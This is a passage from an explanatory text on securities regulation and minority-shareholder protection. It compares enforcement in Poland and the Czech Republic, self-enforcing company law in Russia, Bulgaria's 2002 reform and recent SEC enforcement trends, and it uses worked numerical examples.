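Studies that use the timing of reforms offer better evidence. *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2016) examines two European Union directives, one against market abuse and one on company reporting. Member states put them into force at different times, largely because their legislative procedures differed, so the study could compare countries that had just adopted a directive with countries that had not yet adopted it. Shares became easier to trade after adoption. The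 gains were larger in countries that implemented the directives more strictly and in those with a record of strict regulation, so countries with weak regulators did not catch up by adopting the same rules.

Jackson and Roe cite a study of India by Dharmapala and Khanna that bears more directly on self-dealing. It compared companies that became subject to tougher corporate governance rules, backed by serious public penalties, with similar companies that did not. The companies under the tougher rules rose significantly more in value relative to their assets. The comparison can't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the rules.

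Howell Jackson and Jeffery Zhang reviewed this literature in 2024. *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective*, their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, concludes that newer research has established that enforcement affects markets and not the other way round. Jackson is defending his own earlier finding, and "established" seems too strong worldwide, since the summary's main example is research on the SEC. But the newer research designs address the worst weakness of the 2009 study. The newer findings may also help explain why the Cambridge researchers found no long-run effect when countries strengthened their shareholder laws, if many of those countries did little to enforce them. The contrast between Poland's strict regulator and the Czech Republic's lax one in the 1990s also suggests that enforcement matters, as does research on whether countries prosecute insider trading or merely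 ban it.

### From market size to self-dealing

Most of this evidence concerns the size of stock markets, and a market can grow for reasons that have little to do with controllers, such as investors' trust in brokers. The 2006 scores cover the sale of new shares, whereas James's purchase could happen many years after Buyer first sold shares to the public. Only one of the six disclosure items concerns deals with related parties.

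Regulators' resources had no significant effect on the block premium, which is a closer measure of what controllers take, and were not associated with less concentrated ownership. Disclosure predicted both outcomes. Jackson and Roe suggest that regulators may be better at policing brokers and trading than at policing controllers. Alternatively, countries with many powerful controllers may need to spend more on regulators, which would hide any benefit. Block premiums are available for fewer than 40 countries, too few to determine which explanation is right.

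The law also limits what a regulator can do about James. Far more countries could punish him for hiding his interest than for overcharging Buyer after following the procedure, so a regulator is most useful in making him reveal the deal. Jackson and Roe similarly call disclosure a hybrid of public and private enforcement, because shareholders use the information but often depend on a regulator to make sure it is accurate. Voting shareholders and judges usually decide whether Buyer paid too much.

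### The United States since 2025

The SEC has recently brought far fewer cases. The figures for 2021 to 2025 come from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, and those for 2026 from WilmerHale. Standalone cases exclude follow-up proceedings and actions over late filings.

| Year to September | All enforcement actions | Standalone cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 697 | 434 |
| 2022 | 761 | 463 |
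| 2023 | 784 | 501 |
| 2024 | 583 | 431 |
| 2025 | 456 | 303 |
| 2026 | 348 | 235 |

The sums of money are harder to compare. The SEC obtained orders for a record $17.9 billion in 2025, but $14.9 billion of that came from a single judgment over Robert Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026). The SEC's adjusted total for 2025 is $2.7 billion. In 2026 it obtained orders for $1.1 billion, or $860 million after subtracting amounts covered by other proceedings, and returned $731 million to harmed investors, nearly three times as much as in 2025.

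The SEC's leaders reject case counts as a measure of success. In a statement reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), they accuse their predecessors of using resources to "pursue media headlines and run up numbers". Jackson and Roe also warned against relying on counts, because a feared regulator may need to bring few cases. But companies are unlikely to have become so much better behaved in three years, and the SEC itself says it has changed which cases it pursues. Its new enforcement director, David Woodcock, has named fraud, insider trading and abuses of investors' trust among his priorities. Share-offering frauds and cases against investment advisers made up most of the 2026 standalone cases, so the totals are poor evidence of how the SEC treats controllers who deal with their own companies.

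A new quorum rule also lets a single commissioner act as the full SEC. McRitchie (2026) objects in *SEC Quorum Rule* that the agency adopted it without public comment. McRitchie is a shareholder activist, but the concern about political pressure is reasonable, since one person is easier to influence than several. The 2006 study gave the United States full marks for the regulator's independence and focus, and this rule would not change that, because no item in the score concerns how many commissioners must agree.

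The SEC has made it easier for companies to keep shareholders out of court. Before a company sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement and asks the SEC to let the statement take effect quickly. According to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Issues Policy Statement Permitting Arbitration Clauses in Registration Statements* (2025), the SEC had an unwritten policy of refusing such requests if the company required investors to take their claims to a private arbitrator. The SEC's *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers With Certain Mandatory Arbitration* (2025) ended that policy in September 2025 but took no position on whether state law allows mandatory arbitration. Delaware requires that at least one of its courts be able to hear internal company disputes, which HSF Kramer (2025) reads as effectively ruling out mandatory arbitration.

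SpaceX has adopted bylaws that require arbitration under certain conditions. Legal Theory Blog's *Kahan & Rock on Delaware's Newest Dilemma* (2026) presents an article by two law professors, Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who expect some states to change their laws to permit such bylaws. Supporters want to end class actions, limit demands for documents and reduce wasteful suits. Opponents say insiders will have less to fear.

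Kahan and Rock also argue that a contract binding the company can already send most derivative claims to arbitration. This could help James, because the claim over the trucks belongs to Buyer and he controls what Buyer signs. Kahan and Rock want Delaware to permit mandatory arbitration but require any new clause to be in the company's charter, so that a board could not impose it alone. Changing the charter normally takes a shareholder vote, which James could win with his own 60%.

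## A strict regulator and a hands-off one: Poland and the Czech Republic in the 1990s

The cross-country studies of regulators compare places as different as Luxembourg and Nigeria. Poland and the Czech Republic are a closer match. Both abandoned communism in 1989, reformed their economies quickly and had to write stock market rules almost from scratch. Poland assigned an independent commission to police its market, while the Czech government assigned an office in the finance ministry.

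Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer (2001), in *Coase versus the Coasians*, compare Poland and the Czech Republic to ask whether judges or regulators should enforce the law. The "Coasians" are followers of the economist Ronald Coase who think that investors and companies can protect themselves by contract, with little regulation. Such a contract might forbid James to overcharge Buyer, but it is only useful if a judge is willing to find out what the trucks were worth. A judge who is overworked or new to business cases may postpone the case or let James go.

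### Why an official would investigate

The model in the 2001 paper has one official, who may be a judge or a regulator, and a suspect who is guilty with probability p. The official can investigate and learn the truth, at a personal cost c in time and effort. He gets satisfaction worth b from a correct decision, whether he punishes a guilty suspect or clears an innocent one. He also gets a reward a, such as a bigger budget or a better career, each time he punishes anyone. His average payoffs are

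Let everyone go: (1 − p) × b

Punish everyone: a + p × b

Investigate: b + p × a − c

He therefore investigates only if both of these conditions hold:

c ≤ p × (a + b)

c ≤ (1 − p) × (b − a)

The first makes investigating at least as good as letting everyone go, and the second makes it at least as good as punishing everyone. Suppose b is 10 and one suspect in five is guilty.

| Cost of investigating | Rewards for which the official investigates |
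|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 8.75 |
| 2 | 0 to 7.5 |
| 3 | 5 to 6.25 |
| 4 | None |

A judge with no stake in the outcome has a reward of zero, so he investigates when the cost is 2 but lets everyone go when it is 3. At a cost of 3, a regulator with a reward of 6 would investigate, but one with a reward of 7 would punish everyone without investigating. At a cost of 4, no reward leads the official to investigate, and raising the reward only switches him from letting everyone go to punishing everyone. The highest cost at which some reward leads to investigation is 2 × b × p × (1 − p), or 3.2 in this example.

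Glaeser and his co-authors treat an independent commission with no other task as having a higher a, the reward for finding violations, because it succeeds by finding them. They treat disclosure as lowering c, the effort an investigation takes. Disclosure is safer than raising the reward, because a reward can be too large, while disclosure widens the range of rewards that work.

Suspects may also change their behavior. If officials investigate, fewer people break the rules, and investigating becomes less worthwhile. Officials may then investigate only some cases, and the guilty share of suspects can settle at c / (a + b). With a cost of 3 and a reward of 5, that share is 20%. Disclosure that halved the cost would cut it to 10%.

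### Similar courts, different securities laws

Neither country could rely on its judges. In a 1996 survey on the fair administration of justice, Poland scored 2.92 out of 6 and the Czech Republic 2.93, while New Zealand scored 5.78. On the anti-director rights index, Poland had 3 points out of 6 and the Czech Republic 2. Poland got its extra point for letting shareholders with 20% of a company elect a director. Spamann corrected most of the original scores in that index, so a gap of one point means little.

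The securities laws differed much more.

| | Poland, from 1991 | Czech Republic, from 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Independent Securities Commission | Office in the finance ministry |
| New listings | Regulator's permission and a prospectus | Neither |
| Financial reports | Monthly, quarterly, half-yearly and annual | Annual |
| Other news | All material information | Significant bad news |
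| Large shareholdings | Public at 10%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 66% and 75% | No disclosure |
| Buyer who passes 50% of the votes | Must offer to buy the remaining shares | No such duty |
| Place of trading | Stock exchange only | Anywhere |
| Brokers | Exam, license and a duty of "honest trading" | Light licensing |
| Mutual funds | At most 5% of assets in one company's securities | No such limit |
| Custodian banks, which hold a fund's assets | Must refuse instructions that break the law or the fund's rules | No such duty |

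Václav Klaus, the Czech finance minister and later prime minister, said that reform only required applying the economic philosophy of the University of Chicago. The law professor John Coffee, whose research Glaeser and colleagues draw on, found that the Czech government had set its rules before the creation of the investment funds that later profited from them. The funds therefore cannot have lobbied for weak rules. This strengthens the comparison by removing one way that market misconduct could have caused the weak law.

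### Watching the intermediaries

A regulator cannot watch every company. Suppose a Czech agency had ten inspectors, each able to examine ten firms a year. It would have needed 17 years to examine the 1,698 companies listed in Prague in 1995. If the market depended on 50 brokers, fund managers and custodian banks, the same inspectors could have examined each of them twice a year.

Landis, an architect of American securities regulation and one of the first SEC commissioners, made this argument in the 1930s. He wanted the SEC to license intermediaries and make them responsible for their clients' compliance. An intermediary also has more to lose than a client. A broker who can earn $5 by arranging a secret sale of shares, but would forfeit a business worth $1,000 if caught, will refuse even if the regulator catches only one such sale in a hundred.

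Both regulators could withdraw a license, but Polish law imposed many more duties that an intermediary could breach. The Polish commission could also punish a broker without going to court first. The broker could appeal to an administrative court, but then the delays that help the accused in most systems worked in the regulator's favor.

### How Czech insiders tunneled

The Czech state privatized most large companies by giving citizens vouchers to exchange for shares. Investment Privatization Funds held large stakes in these companies on behalf of small investors. In the typical scheme Coffee described, a fund's managers and a company's managers set up a new firm, sometimes abroad, that they jointly controlled. The fund sold its shares in the company to the new firm below the market price. The company then sold assets or goods to the new firm too cheaply.

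Suppose the fund holds 30% of a company worth $1,000 and sells this stake, worth $300, to the managers' new firm for $150. The company then sells the new firm goods worth $200 for $100. The fund's investors lose $150, the company's other shareholders lose $70, and the managers' firm gains the combined $220.

Each step used a gap in the Czech rules. The fund could sell a large block off the exchange at any price, and the buyer could stay anonymous. If he took control, he did not have to offer to buy the other shareholders' shares. The fund's managers had no clearly defined duty to their investors. If the company had to report its deals with the new owner at all, it could wait until its annual report months later. In Poland, the sale would have had to take place on the exchange, the buyer would have had to reveal himself when his stake reached 10% and again at 20%, and the fund's custodian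 bank would have had its own duty to refuse an unlawful instruction.

In *Rent Extraction by Large Shareholders*, Bena and Hanousek looked for signs of self-dealing in dividends, which go to all shareholders in proportion to their holdings. Czech companies with a majority owner aimed to pay out a small part of their profits. This would be expected if the owners took money in other ways, although a company may also keep its profits to invest.

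### Bank Slaski and Elektrim

When the state privatized Bank Slaski, one of Poland's largest banks, in 1994, the bank's brokerage arm favored insiders in handing out the shares. The Polish commission took away the brokerage's license, even though it was the country's largest broker at the time and the finance ministry objected. The Czech regulator was part of the finance ministry, so it could hardly have acted against the ministry's wishes in this way.

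Elektrim, a large conglomerate, failed to disclose in a prospectus that it had agreed to sell shares in a valuable subsidiary to an outside party below the market price, allegedly as payment for services. When the agreement came to light and shareholders complained, the commission quickly referred the case to a prosecutor. Shareholders also used their rights under company law to try to replace the board, and the top manager had to leave.

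These cases fit the model, but there are only two of them. Glaeser and colleagues did not count the suspicious deals each regulator investigated, and they infer the officials' incentives from the text of the laws. In both countries, the regulator had to leave criminal charges to prosecutors, who hardly ever brought any.

### Listings, market value and new money

| End of year | Listed companies, Poland | Listed companies, Czech Republic | Market value / GDP, Poland | Market value / GDP, Czech Republic |
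|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 44 | 1,024 | 3.3% | 14.9% |
| 1996 | 83 | 1,628 | 6.2% | 32.0% |
| 1998 | 218 | 283 | 14.1% | 24.2% |

In dollars, the Polish market grew almost sevenfold in these four years and the Czech market doubled. Shares in most Czech companies barely traded. The main section of the Prague exchange had 62 companies in 1995 and 10 in 1998.

Yet the Czech market was still larger relative to the economy in 1998. Its size was overstated, because the exchange counted both the funds and the companies whose shares they held. The IMF's *Reports on Observance of Standards and Codes* cites a World Bank estimate that, without this double counting, the Czech market was worth around 14% of GDP in 1997, down from 24.6%. Even 14% exceeds Poland's 9% for that year, and the Polish figure also includes some privatization funds. A researcher who judged the two laws by market value relative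 to GDP, as most of the cross-country studies do, would have rated the Czech law higher.

The difference is much clearer in the money companies raised. From 1991 to 1998, 136 private companies held initial public offerings in Warsaw, and none did in Prague. Between 1996 and 1998, Polish companies raised about $2.5 billion through public share issues, while Czech companies raised nothing this way on the Prague exchange. Some Czech companies did sell new shares to their existing shareholders, in unrecorded amounts, and a foreign-controlled telecoms company raised $134 million in London. The money raised from new shares is the outcome that bears most directly on self-dealing, because outsiders should refuse to buy them if they expect insiders to tunnel.

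### Privatization, banks and other suspects

With only two countries, any other difference between them could explain the result. The most likely alternative explanation is how they privatized. Poland sold many of its companies for cash, one at a time, and another 50 entered the Warsaw exchange that way. The Czech government put well over a thousand on the market at once, whether or not they were suited to it. Most of these would probably have left the exchange under any law, so the fall in Czech listings is weak evidence of the regulator's effect.

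Coffee's account of tunneling also gives privatization a larger role. The schemes depended on fund managers who controlled large stakes with other people's money, and vouchers had created such managers all at once. With little of their own money at risk, these managers may simply have been more tempted than Polish insiders. Coffee still did not conclude that regulation was useless, and critics of regulation count him among the scholars who wanted more of it.

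Glaeser and colleagues reply that privatized Czech companies generally did better than those the state kept, and that relatively few funds did much of the tunneling, so a small agency could have watched them. This is a good argument that regulation would have helped, but it doesn't establish that Polish rules would have given Prague a market like Poland's. The two causes are also hard to separate, because Polish regulation severely limited entry into the mutual fund business for several years.

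Bank lending is another possible explanation. Cull, Matesova and Shirley (2001), in *Ownership structure and the temptation to loot*, found that insiders at large privatized Czech companies borrowed heavily with no intention of repaying and used the money for themselves. State-controlled banks lent to them readily and had little incentive to collect. No stock market rule would have stopped this, and companies with such easy credit had little need to sell shares. But easy credit can't explain why smaller companies, which the banks mostly neglected, didn't sell shares either.

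Poland's economy also grew faster. Its industrial output rose by 73% between 1991 and 1998, while Czech output fell by 3%. The 2001 paper attributes part of the Polish growth to new companies that raised money from shareholders. But growth could equally have led to more new companies seeking that money.

Hungary's rules were stricter than the Czech Republic's but looser than Poland's, and its record on new listings and raising money also fell between theirs. Five new private companies had listed by 1998, and Hungarian companies raised about $80 million in 1997 and 1998. Hungary's market was the largest of the three relative to GDP, but a single phone company made up half of it. Hungary had also sold many companies to foreign owners, which makes this comparison less reliable.

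Stringham, Boettke and Clark (2008), in *Are regulations the answer for emerging stock markets*, reject the whole interpretation. They argue that government intervention had hindered Czech markets from the beginning, that Poland's lead was smaller than it seemed, and that Czech regulators were unqualified and had the wrong incentives. The last point fits the model, in which an official who gains nothing from investigating lets everyone go. The disagreement is over whether a government that produced such officials can produce better ones. Poland's government did produce better officials, although its courts were no better than the Czech courts.

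Czech companies and investors tried to find substitutes for regulation and failed, which suggests that regulation was necessary. Czech funds formed associations, but some of the powerful members were themselves tunneling. Some companies listed their shares in Vienna and Berlin, but they remained subject to Czech law and raised no money there. A company could have promised in its charter to treat investors well, but a Czech judge would have had to enforce the promise. Czech reformers had also expected the market to weed out bad companies, but tunneling can weed out the best ones because they have the most to steal.

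The evidence is therefore stronger on how Czech insiders tunneled than on how much the law contributed to the size of either market. The schemes relied on specific gaps in Czech law that Polish law had closed, but the number of share offerings also depended on growth, banks and privatization.

### The Czech reforms and their aftermath

The Czech government began to tighten its rules in 1996. It required large shareholders to disclose their stakes, regulated the funds more closely, restricted trading off the exchange and partly separated investment banking from ordinary banking. An independent Securities Commission followed in April 1998. It made investment firms apply for new licenses and strengthened disclosure, and the IMF credited it with tangible results. After broader reforms in 2001, the World Bank's *Corporate Governance Country Assessment* still called for more attention to related-party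 transactions and stronger enforcement.

Stringham and Boettke (2006) argued that the stricter Czech rules burdened markets with no noticeable benefit, and that good governance comes from companies competing for investors. Later evidence partly supports them. According to the Czech Ministry of Finance's *National Strategy CZ Capital Market* (2019), Czechs kept 12% of their savings in the capital market and 51% in bank accounts, and companies still relied mainly on bank loans. Warsaw's exchange, by contrast, became the largest in the region, and the index provider FTSE Russell reclassified Poland as a developed market in 2018. The stricter Czech rules may have done little good, or they may have come too late for investors who had already lost money to the funds.

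## Rules designed to work where courts are weak

A country with poor judges and no regulator like Poland's can still write its company law so that outside shareholders need little help from judges or regulators. Kraakman and Black (1996) call this approach self-enforcing in *A Self-Enforcing Model of Corporate Law*. The two American law professors developed it while helping to draft a model statute for Russia. They argue that statutes copied from rich countries don't suit emerging economies, where most companies have a controller whom courts, markets and business customs do little to restrain.

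A "self-enforcing" law gives large outside shareholders votes and procedures with which they can protect themselves, and relies on courts only as a last resort. It mostly avoids bans, so a company can still make a good deal with its controller if the other shareholders agree.

When a case does reach a judge, simple rules make it easier to decide. If James buys the trucks without the required vote, the judge can establish the breach from the minutes of the shareholders' meeting, without hearing experts on the price of used trucks. If Glaeser and his co-authors are right, even a small saving of effort can determine whether a judge investigates at all.

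The model also relies on severe penalties to make up for rare enforcement. Such penalties can compensate for courts that are slow or overworked, but they do much less where judges are corrupt. Suppose James has a 2% chance of being caught and can make any case disappear with a $100 bribe. On average, he keeps $28 of his $30 gain, however large the statutory penalty.

### Cumulative voting

Under ordinary voting, shareholders vote on each board seat separately, so James, who owns 60% of Buyer, can fill every seat. Cumulative voting gives each share as many votes as there are seats, and its owner can cast them all for one candidate. Kraakman and Black would make cumulative voting mandatory so that large minority shareholders could elect someone to the board of a controlled company.

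Suppose a company has 100 shares and nine board seats, and each share carries nine votes. An investor with 11 shares can give all 99 of her votes to one candidate. The other shareholders have 801 votes, which is only 89 for each of nine rival candidates, so they can't keep hers off the board. If she had 10 shares, she would have 90 votes, and the others could tie her by giving 90 to each of their nine candidates. She therefore needs 11 shares to be sure of a seat.

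In general, if the owners of S shares vote and there are D seats to fill, a group is sure of n seats when its holding is greater than

n × S / (D + 1)

With 100 shares voting, the numbers are as follows.

| Seats to fill | Shares needed for one seat | Shares needed for two seats |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 51 |
| 5 | 17 | 34 |
| 7 | 13 | 26 |
| 9 | 11 | 21 |

Buyer's board has five seats, and shareholders other than James hold 40 of every 100 shares. They can win two seats if they vote together, and two investors with 20 shares each could win one seat each. But if four investors with 10 shares each back different candidates, they win no seats, because each has only 50 votes and James can give five candidates 60 votes each.

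James could make it harder for minority shareholders to elect a director by shrinking the board, or by having shareholders elect only part of it each year. If they fill three seats of a nine-member board at a time, an investor needs 26 shares instead of 11 to elect one director. The law also has to stop James from dismissing a single director by ordinary majority, or he could remove the minority's director at the next meeting.

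One director out of five can't outvote James's people, but he can read the company's papers and warn other shareholders. In China, directors appointed by minority shareholders objected to related-party deals far more often than independent directors did.

### Double approval, new shares and the right to leave

Kraakman and Black's model requires both the board and the shareholders to approve any deal in which an insider has an interest. Cumulative voting makes the board's approval more useful, because the board may then include a director whom the controlling shareholder did not choose. Shareholders can still reject the deal, and later evidence from Israel and India suggests that such votes restrain controllers.

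Pre-emptive rights protect against dilution by giving each shareholder the first chance to buy new shares in proportion to what he already owns. In the earlier example, where the controller bought 100 new shares at $1 instead of $10, the minority's 40 shares lost $180 of their $400 value. With pre-emptive rights, the minority could have bought 40 of the new shares for $40 and lost nothing, because its 80 shares would have been worth $5.50 each, or $440 in total.

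In *How Does Law Affect Finance?*, Atanasov and colleagues give a formula for this loss. As a fraction of the minority's original wealth, it is

d × (1 − k) × i / (1 + i)

where d is the discount at which the company sells the new shares, i is the number of new shares for each old one, and k is how much of its due portion the minority buys. In the example, d is 0.9, i is 1 and k is 0, which gives a loss of 45%. The formula also shows where a law can intervene. Pre-emptive rights push k towards 1, and a minimum price limits d. A shareholder vote lets the minority limit any of the three.

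A pre-emptive right does little for a shareholder who has no cash or hears about the offer too late. Letting shareholders sell the right solves the first problem. The right to pay $1 for a share that will be worth $5.50 should sell for about $4.50, so a minority with 40 rights could sell them for $180, the amount it would have lost through dilution.

Shareholders must also trust the controller not to force them out later at an even lower price. Otherwise, buying more shares only increases what they can lose. A self-enforcing law therefore includes a right to sell out at a fair price, for example when someone takes control of the company. This right is the hardest part to enforce with simple rules, because someone has to decide what is fair. With a formula based on the market price, the judge doesn't have to decide, but the controller may be able to influence that price.

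### Russia's law of 1996

Russia's new company law took effect on January 1, 1996. Black, Kraakman and Tarassova (1998), in *Guide to the Russian Law on Joint Stock Companies*, describe the self-enforcing model as the theory behind it. The law gave the shareholders' meeting a say on new share issues, on deals with interested parties, and on purchases or sales worth at least a quarter of the company's assets.

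Breaches of company law were still rampant eight years later, according to Ikemoto and Iwasaki's *Corporate Governance in Transition Economies* (2004). Investors evidently expected little protection. Fox and Heller note in *Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes* that even at their peak, before the 1998 financial crisis, Russia's 200 largest companies were together worth only about $130 billion, less than Intel. They attribute much of this low valuation to the likelihood that insiders would mismanage the companies or keep the cash, but political instability and the risk of expropriation also held prices down.

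Some of the trouble came from the law's design. It distinguished open companies, whose shares anyone could buy, from closed ones, which could have at most 50 shareholders and did not have to publish their accounts. But the 50-shareholder limit did not apply to closed companies founded before the law took effect. One of these, the sugar plant Izumrud, stayed closed with more than 1,000 shareholders. By July 2001, Russia had over 370,000 closed companies and about 60,000 open ones. Most closed companies were presumably small firms that suited the form, but Ikemoto and Iwasaki found many large industrial companies among them.

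In a closed company, shareholders who wanted to sell had to offer their shares to the company and the other shareholders first. Managers may have used this rule to buy up their employees' shares. The rule resembles a pre-emptive right to new shares but can have the opposite effect, because it keeps outsiders from building a stake large enough to elect a director.

The rules on the board had a gap as well. They limited the share of board seats that members of the company's management committee could hold, eventually to a quarter. A company could avoid the limit by not having such a committee. Outsiders could create one only by amending the company's charter, which took three-quarters of the votes, so managers and friendly employees with just over 25% could block them.

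Other rules failed because managers ignored them. In August 1996, a presidential decree required closed companies in which the state owned at least a quarter of the shares to become open by the end of the year. It set no penalty, and many managers treated it as a recommendation. The decree shows that a clear rule can fail without penalties, but it isn't evidence against Kraakman and Black's model, which calls for severe ones.

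The law's drafters mostly blame the way Russia privatized. In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000) admit that they had supported rapid mass privatization. They had hoped the chance of profit would revive the old state enterprises, but it did not. They came to think that rapid mass privatization was likely to lead to massive self-dealing unless a country already had good institutions for controlling it, which a country just leaving central planning would not have. They also thought the way Russia sold control of companies made the problem worse.

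This account is candid, but it is also convenient for people who helped write the statute. The model was meant for a country with weak institutions, so if it could work only where institutions were already good, it failed at its main purpose. A fairer defense is that the law came too late. By the time the law took effect, Russia had already privatized about 14,000 state enterprises through vouchers, and insiders controlled many of them.

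Insider ownership weakens a law that relies on outside shareholders. In *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 Russian investment funds, which made up 69% of the voucher funds by size and held shares in about 5,000 companies. They argue that the funds, like most other outside investors, had relatively little influence because insiders dominated the companies.

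Insider ownership can also defeat a vote of disinterested shareholders. Suppose a manager with 20% of a company wants to sell it his trucks. His employees hold 45% and outsiders 35%. The law excludes the manager's shares but counts the employees', because they have no formal interest in the deal. The employees then have 45 of the remaining 80 votes. If they vote as their boss wishes, they can approve the deal even though every outsider opposes it.

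Fox and Heller also stress who received the shares at the start. They add as a second cause that the state drew many companies' boundaries in ways that made no economic sense. Russia's weak courts and lack of transparency, they argue, were common to all post-socialist economies and so can't explain why its companies did worse than those elsewhere. This overstates the similarity, because Poland had a much stricter securities regulator than the Czech Republic. But they are right that company law has limited effect when the company should not exist. Cumulative voting won't help the owners of a factory that uses up more value than it produces, except perhaps by helping them close it.

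Taxes undermined the law too. Many companies owed so much back tax that the state could seize any income they reported, so managers had good reason to hide income from both the tax office and shareholders. Fox and Heller judged most company accounts to be fictional. Rules with a numerical threshold depend on reliable accounts. Without them, even a simple rule requiring a vote on deals worth a quarter of the company's assets is open to dispute, because the value of those assets is uncertain.

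Insiders in Russia also had more to gain from self-dealing, and the penalty needed to deter an insider grows in proportion to his gain. The same law might have deterred insiders at a Polish manufacturer but not at a Russian oil company.

None of this shows how much each cause contributed. Fox and Heller had to rely mainly on anecdotes and surveys because companies published so little credible information. Nor can anyone observe what Russian insiders would have done under a weaker law.

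### Bulgaria's reform of 2002

Bulgaria offers better evidence because it tightened specific rules on a known date and its companies filed usable data. Atanasov and colleagues studied the reform, which followed a few especially bad years for minority shareholders. The state had privatized 1,040 listed companies in 1998. Of the 822 that the researchers could follow, 560 later diluted their shareholders or left the stock exchange, most of them before the reform.

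Bulgarian shareholders already had pre-emptive rights, but they could not sell them, and companies gave them little time to respond and often failed to notify them properly. Companies could also price new shares as low as par value, which was usually far below what the shares were worth. In December 2000, the drug company Sofarma announced an issue at 1 lev a share when its shares were trading at around 13 lev. The issue increased the number of shares by 536%. Minority shareholders bought about two-thirds of the new shares they were entitled to, but by the formula above they still lost more than a quarter of the market value of their holding.

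A controller who wanted to buy out the minority had to pay at least the average market price of the previous three months, weighted by trading volume. A weak court can apply a rule this simple, but controllers found easy ways around it. If nobody had traded the shares for three months, the company could leave the exchange without offering the minority anything. Of 492 companies that left, 386 left this way.

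Others pushed the average price down by trading large blocks at low prices with people tied to them. In seven cases that Atanasov and colleagues examined, such trades made up an average of 89% of the volume, at an average discount of 81%. With those figures, if other investors were paying $10 a share, the official average would be about $2.80.

The new law made pre-emptive rights tradable on the stock exchange. It required a shareholder whose stake reached 50%, 67% or 90% to offer to buy everyone else's shares. A company could leave the exchange only after its largest owner had reached 90%. A majority of the minority shareholders had to approve the price, and so did the securities regulator, which calculated a minimum from the company's expected cash flow and the value of similar companies. Controllers had to pay that minimum or the three-month average share price, whichever was higher.

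Only part of Bulgaria's approach is self-enforcing. The country left new share issues mainly to shareholders, but had a reorganized regulator with greater powers decide what counted as a fair price. The results therefore don't show what shareholders could have achieved alone.

| Outcome | Before 2002 | From 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Portion of its due new shares that the minority bought (k) | About 0 | About 1 |
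| Buyout offers that controllers later raised | 0 of 10 | 10 of 21 |
| Average buyout price relative to sales | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Median buyout price relative to sales | 0.07 | 0.30 |

For the figures on new shares, a useful comparison group is the 79 other companies that diluted their shareholders after leaving the exchange. The new law did not apply to them, and the minority's participation did not improve. Atanasov and colleagues know of no Bulgarian company that sold shares before the reform to raise money rather than to dilute its shareholders. Such offerings began afterwards. The buyout figures cover only 31 offers, but the increase is statistically significant and about as large after allowing for changes in the value of other companies.

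The researchers used the events of 1999 to 2001 to estimate how likely each remaining company was to dilute its shareholders or leave the exchange. To see how investors valued the protection, they then compared high-risk companies with low-risk ones before and after the reform. Their main measure was Tobin's q, the market value of a company's shares plus its debts, divided by the book value of its assets. It averaged 0.51 before the reform, so investors valued a typical company at about half the book value of its assets.

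After the reform, q rose by 0.08 more for each standard deviation of delisting risk, and by 0.10 more for each standard deviation of dilution risk. Most of the rise came in the first quarter of 2002, when the regulator began to enforce the new rules. In that quarter, the average q of high-risk companies rose by 40% or 80% relative to other companies, depending on the definition of risk.

Bulgaria had a new government at the time, which also cut the capital gains tax, but such changes affected low-risk companies too. A cause other than the reform would have had to favor the exposed companies in the same few months. It would also have had to favor two rather different groups, because the companies most likely to dilute their shareholders were generally not those most likely to leave the exchange.

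### When controllers switch methods

Return on assets fell at the same high-risk companies whose market value rose. An increase of one standard deviation in either risk was associated with a decline of about 5 percentage points, when the average return was only 4%. Atanasov and colleagues infer from this decline that insiders switched to cash flow tunneling. They acknowledge that profits at these companies might have fallen for another reason. The decline is large enough to raise doubts about whether diversion accounts for all of it. But a general slump at large companies, for example, would not produce this pattern, because larger companies had a higher risk of dilution and a lower risk of delisting, and profits fell more where either risk was higher.

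An example from the study shows how shareholders can gain even when the controller switches. Company A would be worth $100 a share if nobody tunneled. Its controller has a 75% chance of making a large dilutive issue that costs the minority 60% of its wealth. If he does, there is a 75% chance that he will then buy the minority out at a 60% discount. Investors therefore reduce the price by

0.75 × [1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.75 × 0.6)] = 58.5%

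and pay $41.50. The next table applies the same formula to different reforms, assuming that the chances of dilution and a buyout stay the same.

| Rules in force | Share price |
|---|---|
| Neither protection | $41.50 |
| Effective pre-emptive rights only | $66.25 |
| Fair buyout price only | $55.00 |
| Both | $100.00 |
| Both, but the controller now diverts a quarter of earnings | $75.00 |

The two protections add $58.50 to the share price together, but only $24.75 and $13.50 separately. Each adds more when the other is in place, because a controller who is prevented from either diluting the minority or forcing it out cheaply may still do the other. Testing either rule alone would therefore underestimate their combined effect. The row for pre-emptive rights also rests on an optimistic assumption, since shareholders who fear a cheap buyout may not buy the new shares.

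The switch to diverting cash flow costs A's shareholders $25 of the possible gain, but they are still far better off than before. At a second company, B, the controller never diluted shareholders but always diverted a quarter of the earnings. As diversion becomes more common elsewhere, he can more easily get away with taking 35%, and B's shares fall from $75 to $65. A reform can therefore hurt shareholders in companies whose controllers never committed the abuse it was meant to stop.

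A controller who switches methods after a reform may earn less from the new method but cost the minority more. Suppose a controller with 60% used to take $50 from the minority through cheap share issues. After a reform, he instead sells his company's goods too cheaply to a firm he owns outright. The company loses $150, of which his firm gains $100 and $50 is wasted on middlemen and lost customers. He bears $90 of the company's loss, so he makes only $10, while the minority loses $60 instead of $50. In Bulgaria, the rise in share values suggests that minority shareholders gained on balance, which a fall in the number of dilutive issues would not have been enough to establish.

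Yafeh and colleagues looked for such switching in Israel, but few other studies of a single rule do. When a study counts only the deals that a rule covers, the fall in those deals may greatly overstate the rule's effect on what insiders take.

Lawmakers could respond with rules against cash flow tunneling, but these are harder to keep simple. A share issue or a buyout happens once, on a known date, so the law can require a vote or an offer. Sales like Gazprom's continue month after month, and no one can tell that anything is wrong without knowing the right price. Simple rules are therefore most useful against the tunneling that is easiest to see, which gives a controller good reason to choose kinds that only a capable auditor, regulator or judge could detect.

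## Insider trading bans: passing them and enforcing them

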